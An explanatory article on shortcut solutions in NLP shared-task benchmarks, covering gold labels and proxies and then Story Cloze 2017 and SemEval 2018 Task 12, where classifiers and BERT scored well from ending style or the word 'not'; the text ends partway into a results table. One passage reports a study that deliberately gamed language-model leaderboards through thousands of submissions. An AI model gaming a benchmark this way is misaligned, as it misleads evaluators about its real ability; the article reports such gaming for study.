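# Shortcut solutions in shared-task benchmarks

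## Shared tasks, gold labels and what counts as a shortcut

A shared task is a public competition in which teams submit systems and the organisers score every system on the same hidden test set. The format is most common in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Researchers in other areas run similar competitions and call them challenges, benchmarks or evaluation campaigns. Some shared tasks date back to the 1980s. In *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021) counted 67 at three major NLP conferences in 2020.

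Research groups working independently test their methods on different data and score them in different ways, so their results can't be compared directly. A shared task makes them comparable by giving every group the same data and scoring method. But the score depends only on the answers, so a system can do well, and sometimes win, by producing right answers in ways the organisers never intended.

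### How a shared task runs

SemEval, a long-running series of shared tasks on how well programs handle meaning in language, follows a fairly typical timetable. For the 2027 round, organisers had to have training data ready by 1 September 2026. This data consists of texts with their correct answers, which teams use to build their systems. The evaluation data was due internally by 1 December and is not made public. Scoring runs from 10 to 31 January 2027, papers follow in February, and the workshop takes place in the summer. Organisers must also give teams a standard scoring program and a baseline, which is a simple system to start from and beat, and check that the people who labelled the data agreed with one another well enough.

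*SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect polarisation, roughly hostility between social or political groups, in online posts in 22 languages. The dataset had about 74,000 posts for training, 3,700 for development and 33,000 for the test. During the development phase, the leaderboard was open and each participant could submit up to 999 times. The leaderboard then closed for the test, where each participant had five submissions and only the last one counted.

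The score was macro F1. F1 combines precision (how many of the posts a system flags are polarised) with recall (how many of the polarised posts it flags), and the macro version computes F1 for each possible answer and averages the results. *POLAR* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2025), the paper that presents the dataset, reports that about 91% of the Khmer posts are labelled "polarised". A program that always answered "polarised" would be right about 91% of the time on such data, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.48, because its F1 for the other answer would be zero.

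The published results list only teams that wrote a system paper, a description of what they built. This rule matters because a rank alone doesn't show what method a team used. In *Sharing Is Caring*, Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017) reviewed about 100 shared tasks from 2014 to 2016 and found that roughly 9% of teams had published no description. They also warned that competitors may tune a system to one dataset and one metric, and then be less keen to write about it.

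### How a gold label comes about

A gold label is the answer a benchmark treats as correct for an item. The annotation process is all the steps that produce this label, including instructions, human judgements, filtering, aggregation and any further computation.

The polarisation data went through many such steps. Experts and native speakers drew up keyword lists and used them to collect posts. Filters removed duplicates and posts that were too short or too long. For some languages, a large language model (LLM) pre-selected posts to raise the share of polarised ones. The organisers then hired crowd workers or trained native speakers as annotators. They kept only crowd workers who reached 0.8 in pilot rounds on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The annotators worked from written guidelines, which the team translated and adapted for each language.

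Agreement on the finished data still ranged from 0.83 in Khmer to 0.13 in Burmese. Naseem and colleagues attribute low agreement partly to real ambiguity, not only to error, and their examples make that plausible. All three annotators marked as polarised a sarcastic post about immigrants' supposed privileges, which mentioned getting tanned in Bodrum and not having to queue at the hospital. They disagreed about a post asking whether new citizens should have to wait ten years to vote, and a yes-or-no label can't record that difference between the two posts.

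Any of these steps can create patterns in the data. If the language model that pre-selected posts had favoured long ones, length would correlate with polarisation for an unrelated reason. Small decisions about how to merge annotators' judgements can matter as much. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) discusses an attempt to rebuild ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure. Different thresholds for annotator agreement produced vastly different datasets.

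Some tasks score systems against answers that no annotator gave. One SemEval 2026 task, on how plausible a given word sense is in a story, scored systems by their correlation with aggregated human judgements. SemEval's 2027 task on changes in word meaning draws on about 120,000 human annotations. One of its tracks uses rank correlation over Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If annotators find a word in its older sense in 90% of uses from one period and 50% from another, the formula gives a divergence of about 0.15, a figure that no annotator chose. Other tasks cluster the judgements by computer before applying a formula.

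A system can match a label of this kind without following the guideline, sorting individual uses or computing the divergence. Under rank correlation, it only has to put the words in the right order. Whether that is a fault depends on what the system uses to match the label.

### Proxies and shortcut solutions

Paullada and colleagues, following Schlangen, separate two meanings of "task". It can mean a description, such as "decide whether this post is polarised", or a set of inputs paired with answers. Teams in a shared task compete on the pairs, although organisers announce the task by its description.

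A proxy is a feature that correlates with the gold labels in the pairs but is not what the task description specifies. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines F_relevant as the subset of input features that matter for solving the task as intended, and counts any correlation between a feature outside F_relevant and the target as spurious. Such correlations come either from the world or from how the data was collected. In photographs of birds, water in the background correlates with waterbirds because waterbirds spend time on water. A photographer's signature might correlate with waterbirds only because of how someone gathered the pictures.

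The data alone don't show whether a feature is a proxy. If the aim were to sort the birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance would be the spurious one. Identifying a proxy therefore requires knowing what the organisers wanted to test, and task descriptions are often imprecise about this.

A shortcut solution is a system whose score depends on a proxy and falls when the proxy stops predicting the label. In an invented example, the task is to spot sarcastic reviews in a test set of 500 sarcastic and 500 sincere ones. System A applies the annotators' guideline imperfectly and gets 700 of the 1,000 right. System B labels every long review sarcastic and every short one sincere. Because 375 of the sarcastic reviews are long and 375 of the sincere ones are short, B gets 750 right and beats A by 75% to 70%.

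The organisers then build a second test set in which half of the sarcastic reviews and half of the sincere ones are long. B gets 250 right in each group and drops to 50%, which is chance level. A stays at 70%, provided its mistakes were unrelated to length.

Real entries seldom rely on a shortcut as completely as B does. A system C might apply the guideline correctly to 400 clear reviews and fall back on length for the other 600. If length is right for three quarters of those, C scores 85% on the first set but only 70% on the balanced set, the same as A. Fifteen of C's 85 points came from the proxy, so dependence on a shortcut can be a matter of degree.

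Testing for a shortcut solution therefore means breaking the correlation and seeing how the score changes. More test data of the old kind won't reveal a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the positions no longer matched the categories, because it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original images, since the moons were smaller. Shape, location and white-pixel count all look equally good as rules when the test images come from the same source as the training images.

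A partial-input baseline takes less work and needs no new test set. Researchers build a system that lacks part of the input the task supposedly requires, then measure how well it performs. System B, a competition entry, is in effect a partial-input baseline. Paullada and colleagues cite studies of argument reasoning and reading comprehension in which models trained on incomplete inputs did quite well, although a person given the same inputs could do little more than guess.

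A strong result of this kind proves that the dataset contains a proxy, but not that any particular competitor uses it. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, trained simple classifiers on surface features of the questions, mostly counts of words and word pairs, in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models. On several benchmarks, the classifiers predicted the correct answers well above chance. The team then checked whether language models did better on the items the classifiers had got right. Some models did, but only on some datasets, and the team called this evidence inconclusive.

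The horse in that title lived in Berlin and became famous around 1904 for tapping out the answers to sums. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the proxy it relied on by testing it when nobody present knew the answer. In *Clever Hans*, he reports that the horse read numbers off cards with 98% success when the questioner knew the number and 8% when nobody present did. It was responding to a tiny upward jerk of the questioner's head. Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, borrowed both the name and the method to examine the winning algorithm from a 2013 music-genre competition. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied the name to an image classifier that recognised horses by a source tag printed on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's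 answer from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the image competition's organisers and participants had missed the tags for many years.

### Contamination, overfitting and other routes

People often confuse several other things with shortcuts. One is contamination, where a system's training data includes test items or their answers. A contaminated system can recall the answer for a particular review without using its length, wording or any other feature that would carry over to another review.

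Repeated submissions can lead to overfitting even without a leak. If a team submits 999 versions of a system that answers 1,000 yes-or-no items by tossing a coin, the luckiest version will score around 55%. Its answers happen to match more of the labels on those 1,000 items, but the team has learned nothing about the task. Closing the leaderboard and allowing five final submissions, as the polarisation task did, limits this kind of overfitting.

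It is less clear how much damage such reuse does in practice. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, note that earlier evidence was mostly reassuring, including an analysis of more than 100 competitions on the platform Kaggle that found little severe overfitting. They then attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions each. When the attacker received feedback only on new records in the overall score, it finished first on the reused test items but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials on average. The figure was 95% when the attacker received feedback on individual tasks, even though this feedback was limited to submissions that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

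Lastly, a legitimate alternative way of finding the same quantity is different from a shortcut. Suppose the task is to say how many seats a theatre has, and the annotators counted them one by one. A system that multiplies the number of rows by the seats per row skips the counting, but its answer is right for a good reason. A system that guesses from the size of the chandelier may also do well, since big halls tend to have big chandeliers, but it fails if someone swaps the chandeliers.

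Two kinds of new test data are enough to separate most of these:

| What lies behind the high score | New items, collected the same way | New items, correlation broken |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut solution | holds | falls |
| Contamination | falls | falls |
| Overfitting through repeated submissions | falls | falls |
| Different route to the same quantity | holds | holds |

The items in a balanced test set have to be new. If the organisers pick them from the old test items, a system that has memorised those items keeps its score and appears to solve the task without a shortcut.

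A method that differs from the human one can even be desirable. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine, for instance, the aim may be to improve on human performance, not to copy how humans decide. They also warn against assuming that a human-like score means a human-like method. In the theatre example, if the front rows are shorter than the back ones, the multiplying system gives a wrong total and the annotators do not. The two methods give the same total only over some range of cases, and a test set drawn entirely from halls with equal rows could not show where that range ends.

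## Story Cloze 2017: choosing the right ending without reading the story

In the Story Cloze Test, a system receives the first four sentences of an everyday story and two candidates for the fifth, and has to pick the right one. In one story, Sammy's coffee grinder breaks, so he puts the beans in a plastic bag and tries to crush them with a hammer. The right ending is "It worked for Sammy." The wrong one is "Sammy was not that much into coffee."

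Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016), in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, presented the test as a replacement for the older Narrative Cloze Test, in which a system had to guess the missing event in a chain. Researchers had found ways to score well on the older test without learning how stories go. Guessing the most frequent events, such as somebody saying something, was an extremely strong baseline. Mostafazadeh and colleagues wanted a test that shallow methods couldn't solve, and they thought it safe to say that any model that did well on theirs had some deeper understanding of stories. About a year later, a classifier that never received the four sentences of the story got 72.4% of the test right.

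### How the labels arose

The designers paid crowd workers to write roughly 49,000 five-sentence stories, a collection known as ROCStories. They then sampled 13,500 of these, removed the fifth sentence and showed the first four to other workers. For each story, one worker wrote two new endings, one right and one wrong. Both had to involve a character from the story and be realistic and sensible when read alone.

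Three more workers rated each story once with each ending, scoring its coherence as −1, 0 or 1. The designers kept a pair only if the right version got three 1s and the wrong version got three 0s. That left 3,742 pairs, which they split into validation and test sets of 1,871 each. People score 100% on these pairs, but the filter had already removed every pair with mixed ratings.

The gold label therefore initially records which kind of ending a worker was trying to write. The raters could reject it, but they judged whether whole stories made sense, not how the endings were worded.

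The designers took several precautions against shortcuts. The same person wrote both endings of a pair, so a system couldn't pick the right one by recognising an author's style. The rule that endings must make sense alone kept out sentences that would be absurd in any story. The designers also tried nine methods on the test, including word overlap with the story, matching its sentiment, and a standard technique for learning chains of events. Eight scored between 47.8% and 55.2%. The best, a neural network trained on ROCStories, reached 58.5%, while always choosing the first ending gave 51.3%.

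These precautions did not prevent or reveal the shortcut that mattered. Having one person write both endings removes differences between authors, but the same person may write differently when producing a right ending and a wrong one. One of the nine methods was a partial-input baseline that ignored the story and chose the ending whose main event got more hits in a search engine. Its score of 52% showed only that wrong endings didn't describe noticeably rarer events. None of the nine methods trained on labelled right and wrong endings, so none could have found an unexpected difference between them.

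### The University of Washington classifier

In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on the endings alone. The official training data was unsuitable because it contained complete stories but no wrong endings. Many teams trained on the validation set instead, according to *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (2018), and Schwartz's team did the same. They split each pair of endings, held back a tenth for tuning, and trained on the remaining 3,366 endings, each labelled right or wrong.

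The classifier represents each ending as a list of numbers. One is the ending's length in words. Others count sequences of one to five words, after a program has replaced every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with its part-of-speech tag. This keeps the sentence's structure but removes most of its content. For example, the wrong ending about Sammy now starts with the tags for a proper noun and a past-tense verb, and ends with the tag for a common noun and a full stop. The remaining numbers count sequences of four characters, which preserve a little of the content. The team kept only sequences that occurred at least five times in the training data, and scaled every number to between 0 and 1.

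Logistic regression then combines the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on into a probability that the ending is right:

p(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Training sets the constant b and the weights w. Among the features found in at least 5% of endings, the strongest sign of a wrong ending was a proper noun at the start, with a weight of 0.21. Other signs of a wrong ending were a common noun at the end, and a proper noun followed by a past-tense verb at the start. Signs of a right ending included the word "and", adjectives, and a final word in "-ed". The wrong ending about Sammy has all three wrong-ending signs, while "It worked for Sammy" has none. The classifier added up many such cues, each of them weak, since a weight of 0.21 changes the odds by a factor of at most e^0.21, or about 1.23.

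The classifier labeled single endings correctly 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The competition guarantees that each pair has exactly one right ending, so when the classifier called both endings right or both wrong, the team reversed the label with the lower probability. The system therefore always picks the ending that the classifier rates more likely to be right.

This rule raised the score to 72.4% without any new information about the story. Some gain is expected because a comparison uses two sentences instead of one. If the scores of right and wrong endings formed two equally wide bell curves, and the two scores in a pair were independent, 64.5% on single endings would become about 70% on pairs. The remaining two points or so may come from comparing endings with the same author and subject, because the effects of author and subject on the two scores cancel out.

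### Adding the story back

The team's competition entry did use the story. They trained a language model, a neural network that assigns probabilities to sequences of words, on the ROCStories collection. Choosing the ending with the higher p(ending | story), the probability of the ending given the story, scored only 55%. They then used a ratio instead:

p(ending | story) / p(ending)

Dividing helps because an ending can be improbable for reasons unrelated to the story. It may contain a rare word, or it may be long, since each further word multiplies in another probability below 1. Suppose the right ending mentions a "passer-by" and has a probability of 1 in 10 billion on its own and 1 in 100 million after the story. A blander wrong ending has a probability of 1 in 100 million on its own and 1 in 50 million after the story. The wrong ending is twice as probable as the right one after the story,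 but the story made the right ending 100 times more likely and the wrong one only twice as likely, so the right ending has the higher ratio.

The language model alone scored 67.7% using the ratio. The team then retrained the style classifier with three more features, the logarithms of the numerator, the denominator and the ratio. The combined system reached 75.2%. Access to the story had added 2.8 points over the endings-only version, or about 52 of the 1,871 test stories.

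### The official ranking

The competition was the shared task of LSDSem 2017, a workshop on linking models of word, sentence and discourse meaning, held in Valencia in April 2017. It departed from the usual format in one respect. The organisers reused the validation and test sets from 2016 and called the challenge "non-blind". Eighteen teams registered and eight took part. The overview, *LSDSem 2017 Shared Task* (2017), by Mostafazadeh, Roth and colleagues, gives this final ranking:

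| Rank | Team | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | msap (University of Washington) | Style of endings plus language model | 75.2% |
| 2 | cogcomp (University of Illinois) | Event sequence, sentiment and topic | 74.4% |
| 3 | tbmihaylov (Heidelberg University) | Word vectors | 72.8% |
| 4 | ukp (TU Darmstadt) | Neural network plus linguistic features | 71.7% |
| 5 | acoli (Goethe University Frankfurt) | Word vectors | 70.0% |
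| 6 | roemmele (University of Southern California) | Neural network on sentence vectors | 67.2% |
| 7 | mflor (Educational Testing Service) | Rules for sentiment and word association | 62.1% |
| 8 | Pranav Goel (IIT Varanasi) | Sentiment and sentence similarity | 60.4% |
| – | Organisers' baseline | Neural network from 2016, retrained | 59.5% |

The winning system was only partly a shortcut solution. But the Washington team would still have come third with its endings-only classifier, ahead of five teams whose systems all used the story.

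The Heidelberg team noticed the same thing in its own system. Mihaylov and Frank (2017), in *Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination*, represented the story and the endings by averaged word vectors, which are lists of numbers derived from the contexts in which words occur. They report 72.4% for their best system, slightly less than the figure in the official table. The system still got 70.7% with vectors for the two endings alone, but 58.2% with features that measured only the similarity between story and ending. They suspected a bias in the annotation process.

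Zheng Cai, Lifu Tu and Kevin Gimpel reached the same result independently in *Pay Attention to the Ending* (2017). Their neural network scored 72.5% from the endings alone and 74.7% with the story. Three groups using rather different methods scored between 70% and 73% without the story, and none gained more than three points by adding it.

In the overview, Mostafazadeh and colleagues called the endings-only score remarkable but did not determine its cause. The classifier might have relied on an artefact of how this test set was created, or learned something general about how stories end.

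### A trace of the writing instruction

Other experiments by Schwartz and colleagues largely settle this. The data also include original endings, the fifth sentences that writers gave their own stories. Both these and the right endings complete their stories properly, so a classifier that had learned what makes an ending good should have had trouble telling them apart. Yet the classifier separated original from right endings with 68.5% accuracy, higher than its 64.5% for right and wrong endings. It separated original from wrong endings with 75.6% accuracy.

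The three groups of endings differ in the task the workers were given. Original endings average 11 words, right endings 8.75 and wrong endings 8.47. People finishing their own story also used more exclamation marks than people finishing someone else's. The classifier detected which instruction the worker was following. It could not assess whether an ending was right or wrong, because that depends on the story, which was not part of its input.

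The reason people write differently when they are trying to be wrong is less certain. Schwartz and colleagues point to research on lying, which found that deceptive texts, like the wrong endings, contain fewer pronouns and more negative language. They suggest that the writing task may alter the writer's state of mind, but say this needs more investigation. Sharma, Allen and colleagues (*Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, 2018) offer a more mundane explanation for part of the difference. Wrong endings use "not", "n't" and "pizza" more often than right ones. A worker who needs a wrong ending quickly can negate the right one, or swap its object for the first common thing they think of.

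Their analysis also helps explain how the designers missed a difference in sentiment. The sentiment program VADER rated right endings more positive on average than wrong ones (0.146 against 0.011), but ratings from a Stanford program showed no significant difference. The designers had used the Stanford program for their two sentiment baselines, which scored around chance. In the 2017 competition, three teams that used word lists instead reported 60–65% accuracy from sentiment alone.

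Better instructions may prevent some of this. People also wrote the pairs of alternatives in COPA, an older test of commonsense reasoning, but they were told to be as brief as possible and to avoid proper names and slang. The Washington classifier scored only 53.2% on COPA. The comparison isn't quite fair, because COPA has only 1,000 examples, which gives a classifier less to learn from. Schwartz and colleagues also suggest avoiding the problem altogether by having people rate existing sentences instead of writing new ones.

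### The revised test set

In 2018, Sharma and colleagues tried to repair the test. They collected 5,000 new stories and tried two ways of getting endings. One kept the old procedure, with one worker writing both endings, but required the endings to stay on the story's subject, differ in length by no more than two words, and have a similar tone where possible. The other kept the story writer's own fifth sentence as the right ending. A different worker then made the wrong ending by editing that sentence, which leaves less room for personal style than writing a new one. The edited story had to stop making sense, and the worker could not change the sentence's length by more than three words or simply insert "not".

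To compare the procedures, the team built an endings-only classifier much like the Washington one. It scored 70.9% on the endings written under restrictions and 69.5% on the edited ones. The difference was small, but the team chose editing. They then kept only the pairs on which all three new raters agreed, 1,571 each for validation and test.

| System | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
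| cogcomp, later version | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| Endings-only classifier | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Word-vector similarity to the story | 53.9% | 59.4% |
| Sentiment matched to the last sentence | 52.2% | 52.5% |

Cogcomp, which had come second at the workshop and led the public leaderboard by February 2018, fell the most on the revised set, where it did worse than a classifier with no access to the story. In the 2017 overview, the organisers had speculated that systems based on language understanding and coherence would generalise better than those relying on quirks of the data. Cogcomp's result seems to count against this, since it was nominally the coherence system. Sharma and colleagues reply that its event and sentiment sequences included the endings, so the bias could enter through those sequences.

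Style may not explain the whole drop. The endings written under restrictions came from nearly the old procedure, and the endings-only classifier lost almost no accuracy on them, but cogcomp had already fallen to 64.9%. A system that had learned only the old style should have lost little there too. Part of cogcomp's 77.6% may have come from overfitting the 2016 items, although some of the new pairs were probably ambiguous at that stage, before the filtering.

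The repair did not remove the proxies entirely. Accuracy without the story was still 64.4%, well above chance, and Sharma and colleagues say the new endings contain hidden patterns they hadn't accounted for. They recommended continuing to update the test, reporting scores on both versions, and making future competitions fully blind.

### Story Cloze and current language models

Scores rose quickly once researchers started from large pretrained language models. In *Story Ending Prediction by Transferable BERT*, Li, Ding and Liu (2019) took BERT, a language model from Google, and trained it further on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other. In MNLI, too, many of the labels can be guessed from one sentence of the pair. After final training on Story Cloze pairs, the model scored 91.8% on the original test and 90.3% on the revised one. The small drop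 suggests that BERT depended much less on the old style cues than cogcomp had, but it doesn't rule out that BERT used patterns that remain in the revised set.

A system can only learn these cues if it trains on labelled endings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, without that training. The largest version scored 51.9% when the endings were ranked without the story. With the story, it scored 79.3% on raw probability and 84.0% on a ratio much like the Washington team's, whose denominator used a short neutral prompt instead of the story. GPT-3 was evidently not already biased toward the style of right endings, so it scored above chance by using the story.

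Models now have almost no room to improve on the task in English. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) lists GPT-4 at 99.6% on the English part of XStoryCloze, a translated version of the test, and 77.6% on the Burmese part. No endings-only system came close to 99.6%. Contamination is harder to rule out as an explanation for the English score, because the English stories have been public since 2016. XStoryCloze also seems to use the unrepaired data, since its 1,511 evaluation stories and 360 training stories add up to 1,871, the size of the original sets.

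Researchers still use the test for experimental models. In October 2026, *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* compared training methods by their accuracy on the English and Swahili stories. Harder successors, such as *QUIET* (2026), are available for the strongest models. In *QUIET*, a model has to fill several connected gaps in a story with its own text. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 12 models tested, averaging 0.76 out of 1 for how well its text met the story's constraints. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo got 0.54.

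Another variant removes the writing instruction as a cue. *GSLM2* (2026), a study of speech language models, uses two spoken versions of the test. One keeps the original wrong endings. The other uses the right ending from a different story as the wrong ending, so both candidates come from people who were trying to write a good ending. This makes the question easier, because an ending from another story is often about something else, and a system can reject it on topic alone.

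## Argument comprehension 2018: a near-human score explained by the word "not"

Task 12 of SemEval 2018 tested whether a program can find the unstated assumption, called a warrant, that connects a reason to a claim. Each item gave a claim, a reason, some background on the debate and two candidate warrants, and the system had to choose the warrant under which the reason supports the claim. In one item, the claim was that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason was that people can choose not to use Google. The candidate warrants were "other search engines don't redirect to Google" and "all other search engines redirect to Google". The first is correct because it means people have a real choice. If the second were true, they wouldn't, and the same reason would support the opposite claim.

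In 2019, after the competition, a language model got 77% of the test items right in its best run, about three points below the average person. The same model reached 71% when it received only the two warrants, without the argument.

### How the warrants came about

In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) started from readers' comments on New York Times debates. Crowd workers marked the reasons in each comment and condensed them. Another worker then had to invent a warrant that would make a reason support the opposite of the commenter's claim. One commenter wanted to ban the declawing of cats because cats need their claws for defence. The wrong warrant was that "most house cats don't face enemies", which turns the same reason into a case for allowing declawing.

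A worker then changed the wrong warrant just enough to make it support the commenter's real claim, producing "most house cats face enemies". After further checks, 1,970 items remained. The 1,210 from debates in 2011–2015 became the training set, the 316 from 2016 the development set and the 444 from 2017 the test set.

This procedure gave the two warrants the same subject and most of the same words, which removed many of the style differences that spoiled the Story Cloze Test. But workers always wrote the wrong warrant first, and the smallest edit that reverses a sentence is often to insert or delete "not". Since they often started with a positive statement, "not" ended up in the right warrant more often than in the wrong one. The cue was far from perfect, and in the cat example "not" is in the wrong warrant.

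Habernal and colleagues checked for one trace of the editing. Because a rewritten sentence might be slightly incoherent, they had a language model choose the less probable of the two warrants. This scored 61.7% on the development set but exactly 50% on the test set.

### The official ranking

*SemEval-2018 Task 12* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) reports results for 21 systems. GIST, from the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea, won with 71.2%, followed by blcu_nlp with 60.6%, ECNU with 60.4% and NLITrans with 59.0%. The other 17 scored between 58.6% and 46.4%, and four of them did worse than the organisers' random guesser, which happened to score 52.7%. Only the top three systems were significantly better than that guesser. In a separate survey, 173 people averaged 79.8% on a sample of the test questions, and those with extensive training in reasoning or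 logic averaged 90.9%.

The winners, Choi and Lee (*GIST at SemEval-2018 Task 12*, 2018), first trained part of their network on MNLI and a similar collection of sentence pairs labelled for inference. Without this pretraining, the system scored 59.9%. They concluded that knowledge about inference had carried over to arguments, and the organisers also thought that outside knowledge might be the key to the task.

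But the organisers had also noticed that every system solved the same 32 test items, and that the right warrant in each of them contained a negation. No system solved another 13 items, where the negation was in the wrong warrant. Habernal and colleagues traced this pattern to the way workers had written the warrants. To remedy it, they proposed adding a copy of each test item with the opposite claim and the answers switched. The official ranking still used the original test set.

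### BERT's 77%

Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao, who had built NLITrans, returned to the task with BERT, the Google language model that later did well on Story Cloze. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reports 20 training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The best run scored 77.0% on the test set. This score is not in the official ranking because BERT was not an entry in the competition.

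The comparison with people also favors BERT, since it sets the best of 20 runs against an average person. Five runs learned little, and the median was 71.2%, the same as GIST's official score. Niven and Kao still found BERT's performance suspiciously high, because solving the Google item takes some idea of what a monopoly is and how redirecting affects choice, and the task doesn't supply that knowledge. They examined the items that were easy for BERT, and "not" appeared again.

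### Applicability, productivity and coverage

Niven and Kao defined three quantities to measure how useful a word is as a cue. Let k be the word and n the number of items.

- Applicability: α_k = the number of items in which exactly one of the two warrants contains k
- Productivity: π_k = the share of those α_k items in which the warrant containing k is the right one
- Coverage: ξ_k = α_k / n

Applicability excludes items where a word occurs in both warrants or in neither, because the word can't help anyone choose between them. With two warrants, a cue is useful if its productivity is above 0.5. Coverage measures how often the cue can be used.

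Over the whole dataset, "not" has a coverage of 0.64 and a productivity of 0.61. A rule that picks the warrant with "not" where it can, and tosses a coin elsewhere, should therefore score

ξ_k × π_k + (1 − ξ_k) × 0.5 = 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.57

In round numbers, the rule applies to 1,260 of the 1,970 items and gets 770 of them right. Flipping a coin for the other 710 gets about 355 more right.

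That leaves a 20-point gap between the rule and BERT's best run. The gap is larger on the test set, where BERT scored its 77%. There the coverage of "not" rises to 0.77 but its productivity drops to 0.52, so the rule would get only about 51.5%, and "not" by itself explains almost none of BERT's test score.

Other cues might make up the difference. Niven and Kao found weaker ones in common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and highly productive ones in pairs such as "will not" and "cannot". BERT could also combine cues. On its easy items it relied on "not" less than two simpler models did, which suggests it had learned when to ignore the word. But these counts don't rule out that BERT also understood some of the arguments.

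### Removing parts of the argument

Niven and Kao therefore trained BERT again on items that lacked the claim or the reason, so there was no argument for a warrant to complete.

| What BERT received | Median test score | Best test score |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Warrants only | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3% | 73.2% |

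The best warrants-only run would have tied with GIST for first place in the competition. The two simpler models scored almost the same with or without the argument. One of them, which averages word vectors, had a mean score of 56.4% with the full item and 56.7% with the warrants alone.

Niven and Kao account for the rest of BERT's 77% by taking its best score with the warrants alone, 71%, and adding the four points gained from the reason and the two from the claim. They conclude that spurious cues explain the entire performance.

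This sum is weaker evidence than it looks because it uses the best run from each row. The medians fall when BERT also receives the reason or the claim. The two gains might also overlap, and an improvement from seeing the claim needn't come from a spurious cue, because systems are supposed to use the claim. The warrants-only row does show that BERT could get most of its score from the warrants alone, but explaining the last six points requires a different test.

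### The negated-claim test set

Niven and Kao then did something close to what the organisers had proposed. They added a copy of every development and test item with the claim negated and the label switched. The copy of the Google item keeps the same reason but has the claim "Google is a harmful monopoly", which makes "all other search engines redirect to Google" the right warrant. Switching the label worked because workers had written each wrong warrant to support the opposite claim. Most of the negated claims were already in the dataset, and a native speaker wrote the others. The test set grew from 444 items to 888.

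The doubling balances the cues. A system that looks only at the warrants receives the same input for an item and its copy, so it picks the same warrant both times. It is right once, and so scores 50% over the pair. The productivity of "not" becomes exactly 0.5, as does that of every other word or combination of words in the warrants, including cues that nobody has discovered. The same holds for a system that also reads the reason, because the reason doesn't change, so a system must use the claim to beat 50%.

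BERT, trained on the original data, averaged 50.4% on this set, with a best run of 53.3%. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". They called the new set adversarial. Benjamin Heinzerling questioned that word in The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, because it usually describes items that mislead a model into a wrong answer, whereas these items only stop the cues from helping.

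### What a chance score rules out

A chance score could in principle hide some real understanding. Suppose BERT understood a share s of the arguments, got both versions of those right, and followed warrant cues on the rest. Its score on the doubled set would be

s + (1 − s) × 0.5 = (1 + s) / 2

A score of 50.4% gives an s of under 1%, and even the best run gives less than 7%. So BERT can't have understood, say, a third of the arguments and guessed the rest from cues. On these assumptions, the cues also account for the last six points.

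However, a model that followed the original arguments but overlooked the "not" in a claim would also pick the same warrant twice and score 50%. Such a model would miss something essential, but it would do more than count words in the warrants. The warrants-only runs make this a less likely description of BERT, though they don't exclude it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, found a similar insensitivity when they added, deleted, replaced or swapped words in items from this task and two others. The language models tended to keep their answer even when the right one had changed.

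Some of the new labels may also be unreliable. Workers had rated how logical each wrong warrant was on a scale from 0 to 2, and the designers kept those averaging at least 0.68. A warrant that made a poor case for the opposite claim becomes the right answer in the copy. The human average of 79.8% comes from the original items, so it doesn't measure how well people would do on the copies.

The scope of the conclusion depends most on the choice of training data. In an erratum on the page for their code, *Probing Neural Network Understanding of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Niven and Kao explain that BERT had trained on the original claims and not on negated ones. In that data, a model can score well using cues in the warrants, with little need to use the claim. The corrected paper adds that training on negated claims does raise scores above chance, which Niven and Kao attribute to further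 cues in combinations of claim and warrant. The fall to chance is therefore good evidence about what BERT learned from the competition's training data, but not evidence that BERT couldn't have learned anything better from other data.

### Later results on the revised set

Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020), in *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, rebuilt six of the competition systems and ran them on both versions of the data.

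| Official rank | System | Official score | Rebuilt, original test | Rebuilt, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
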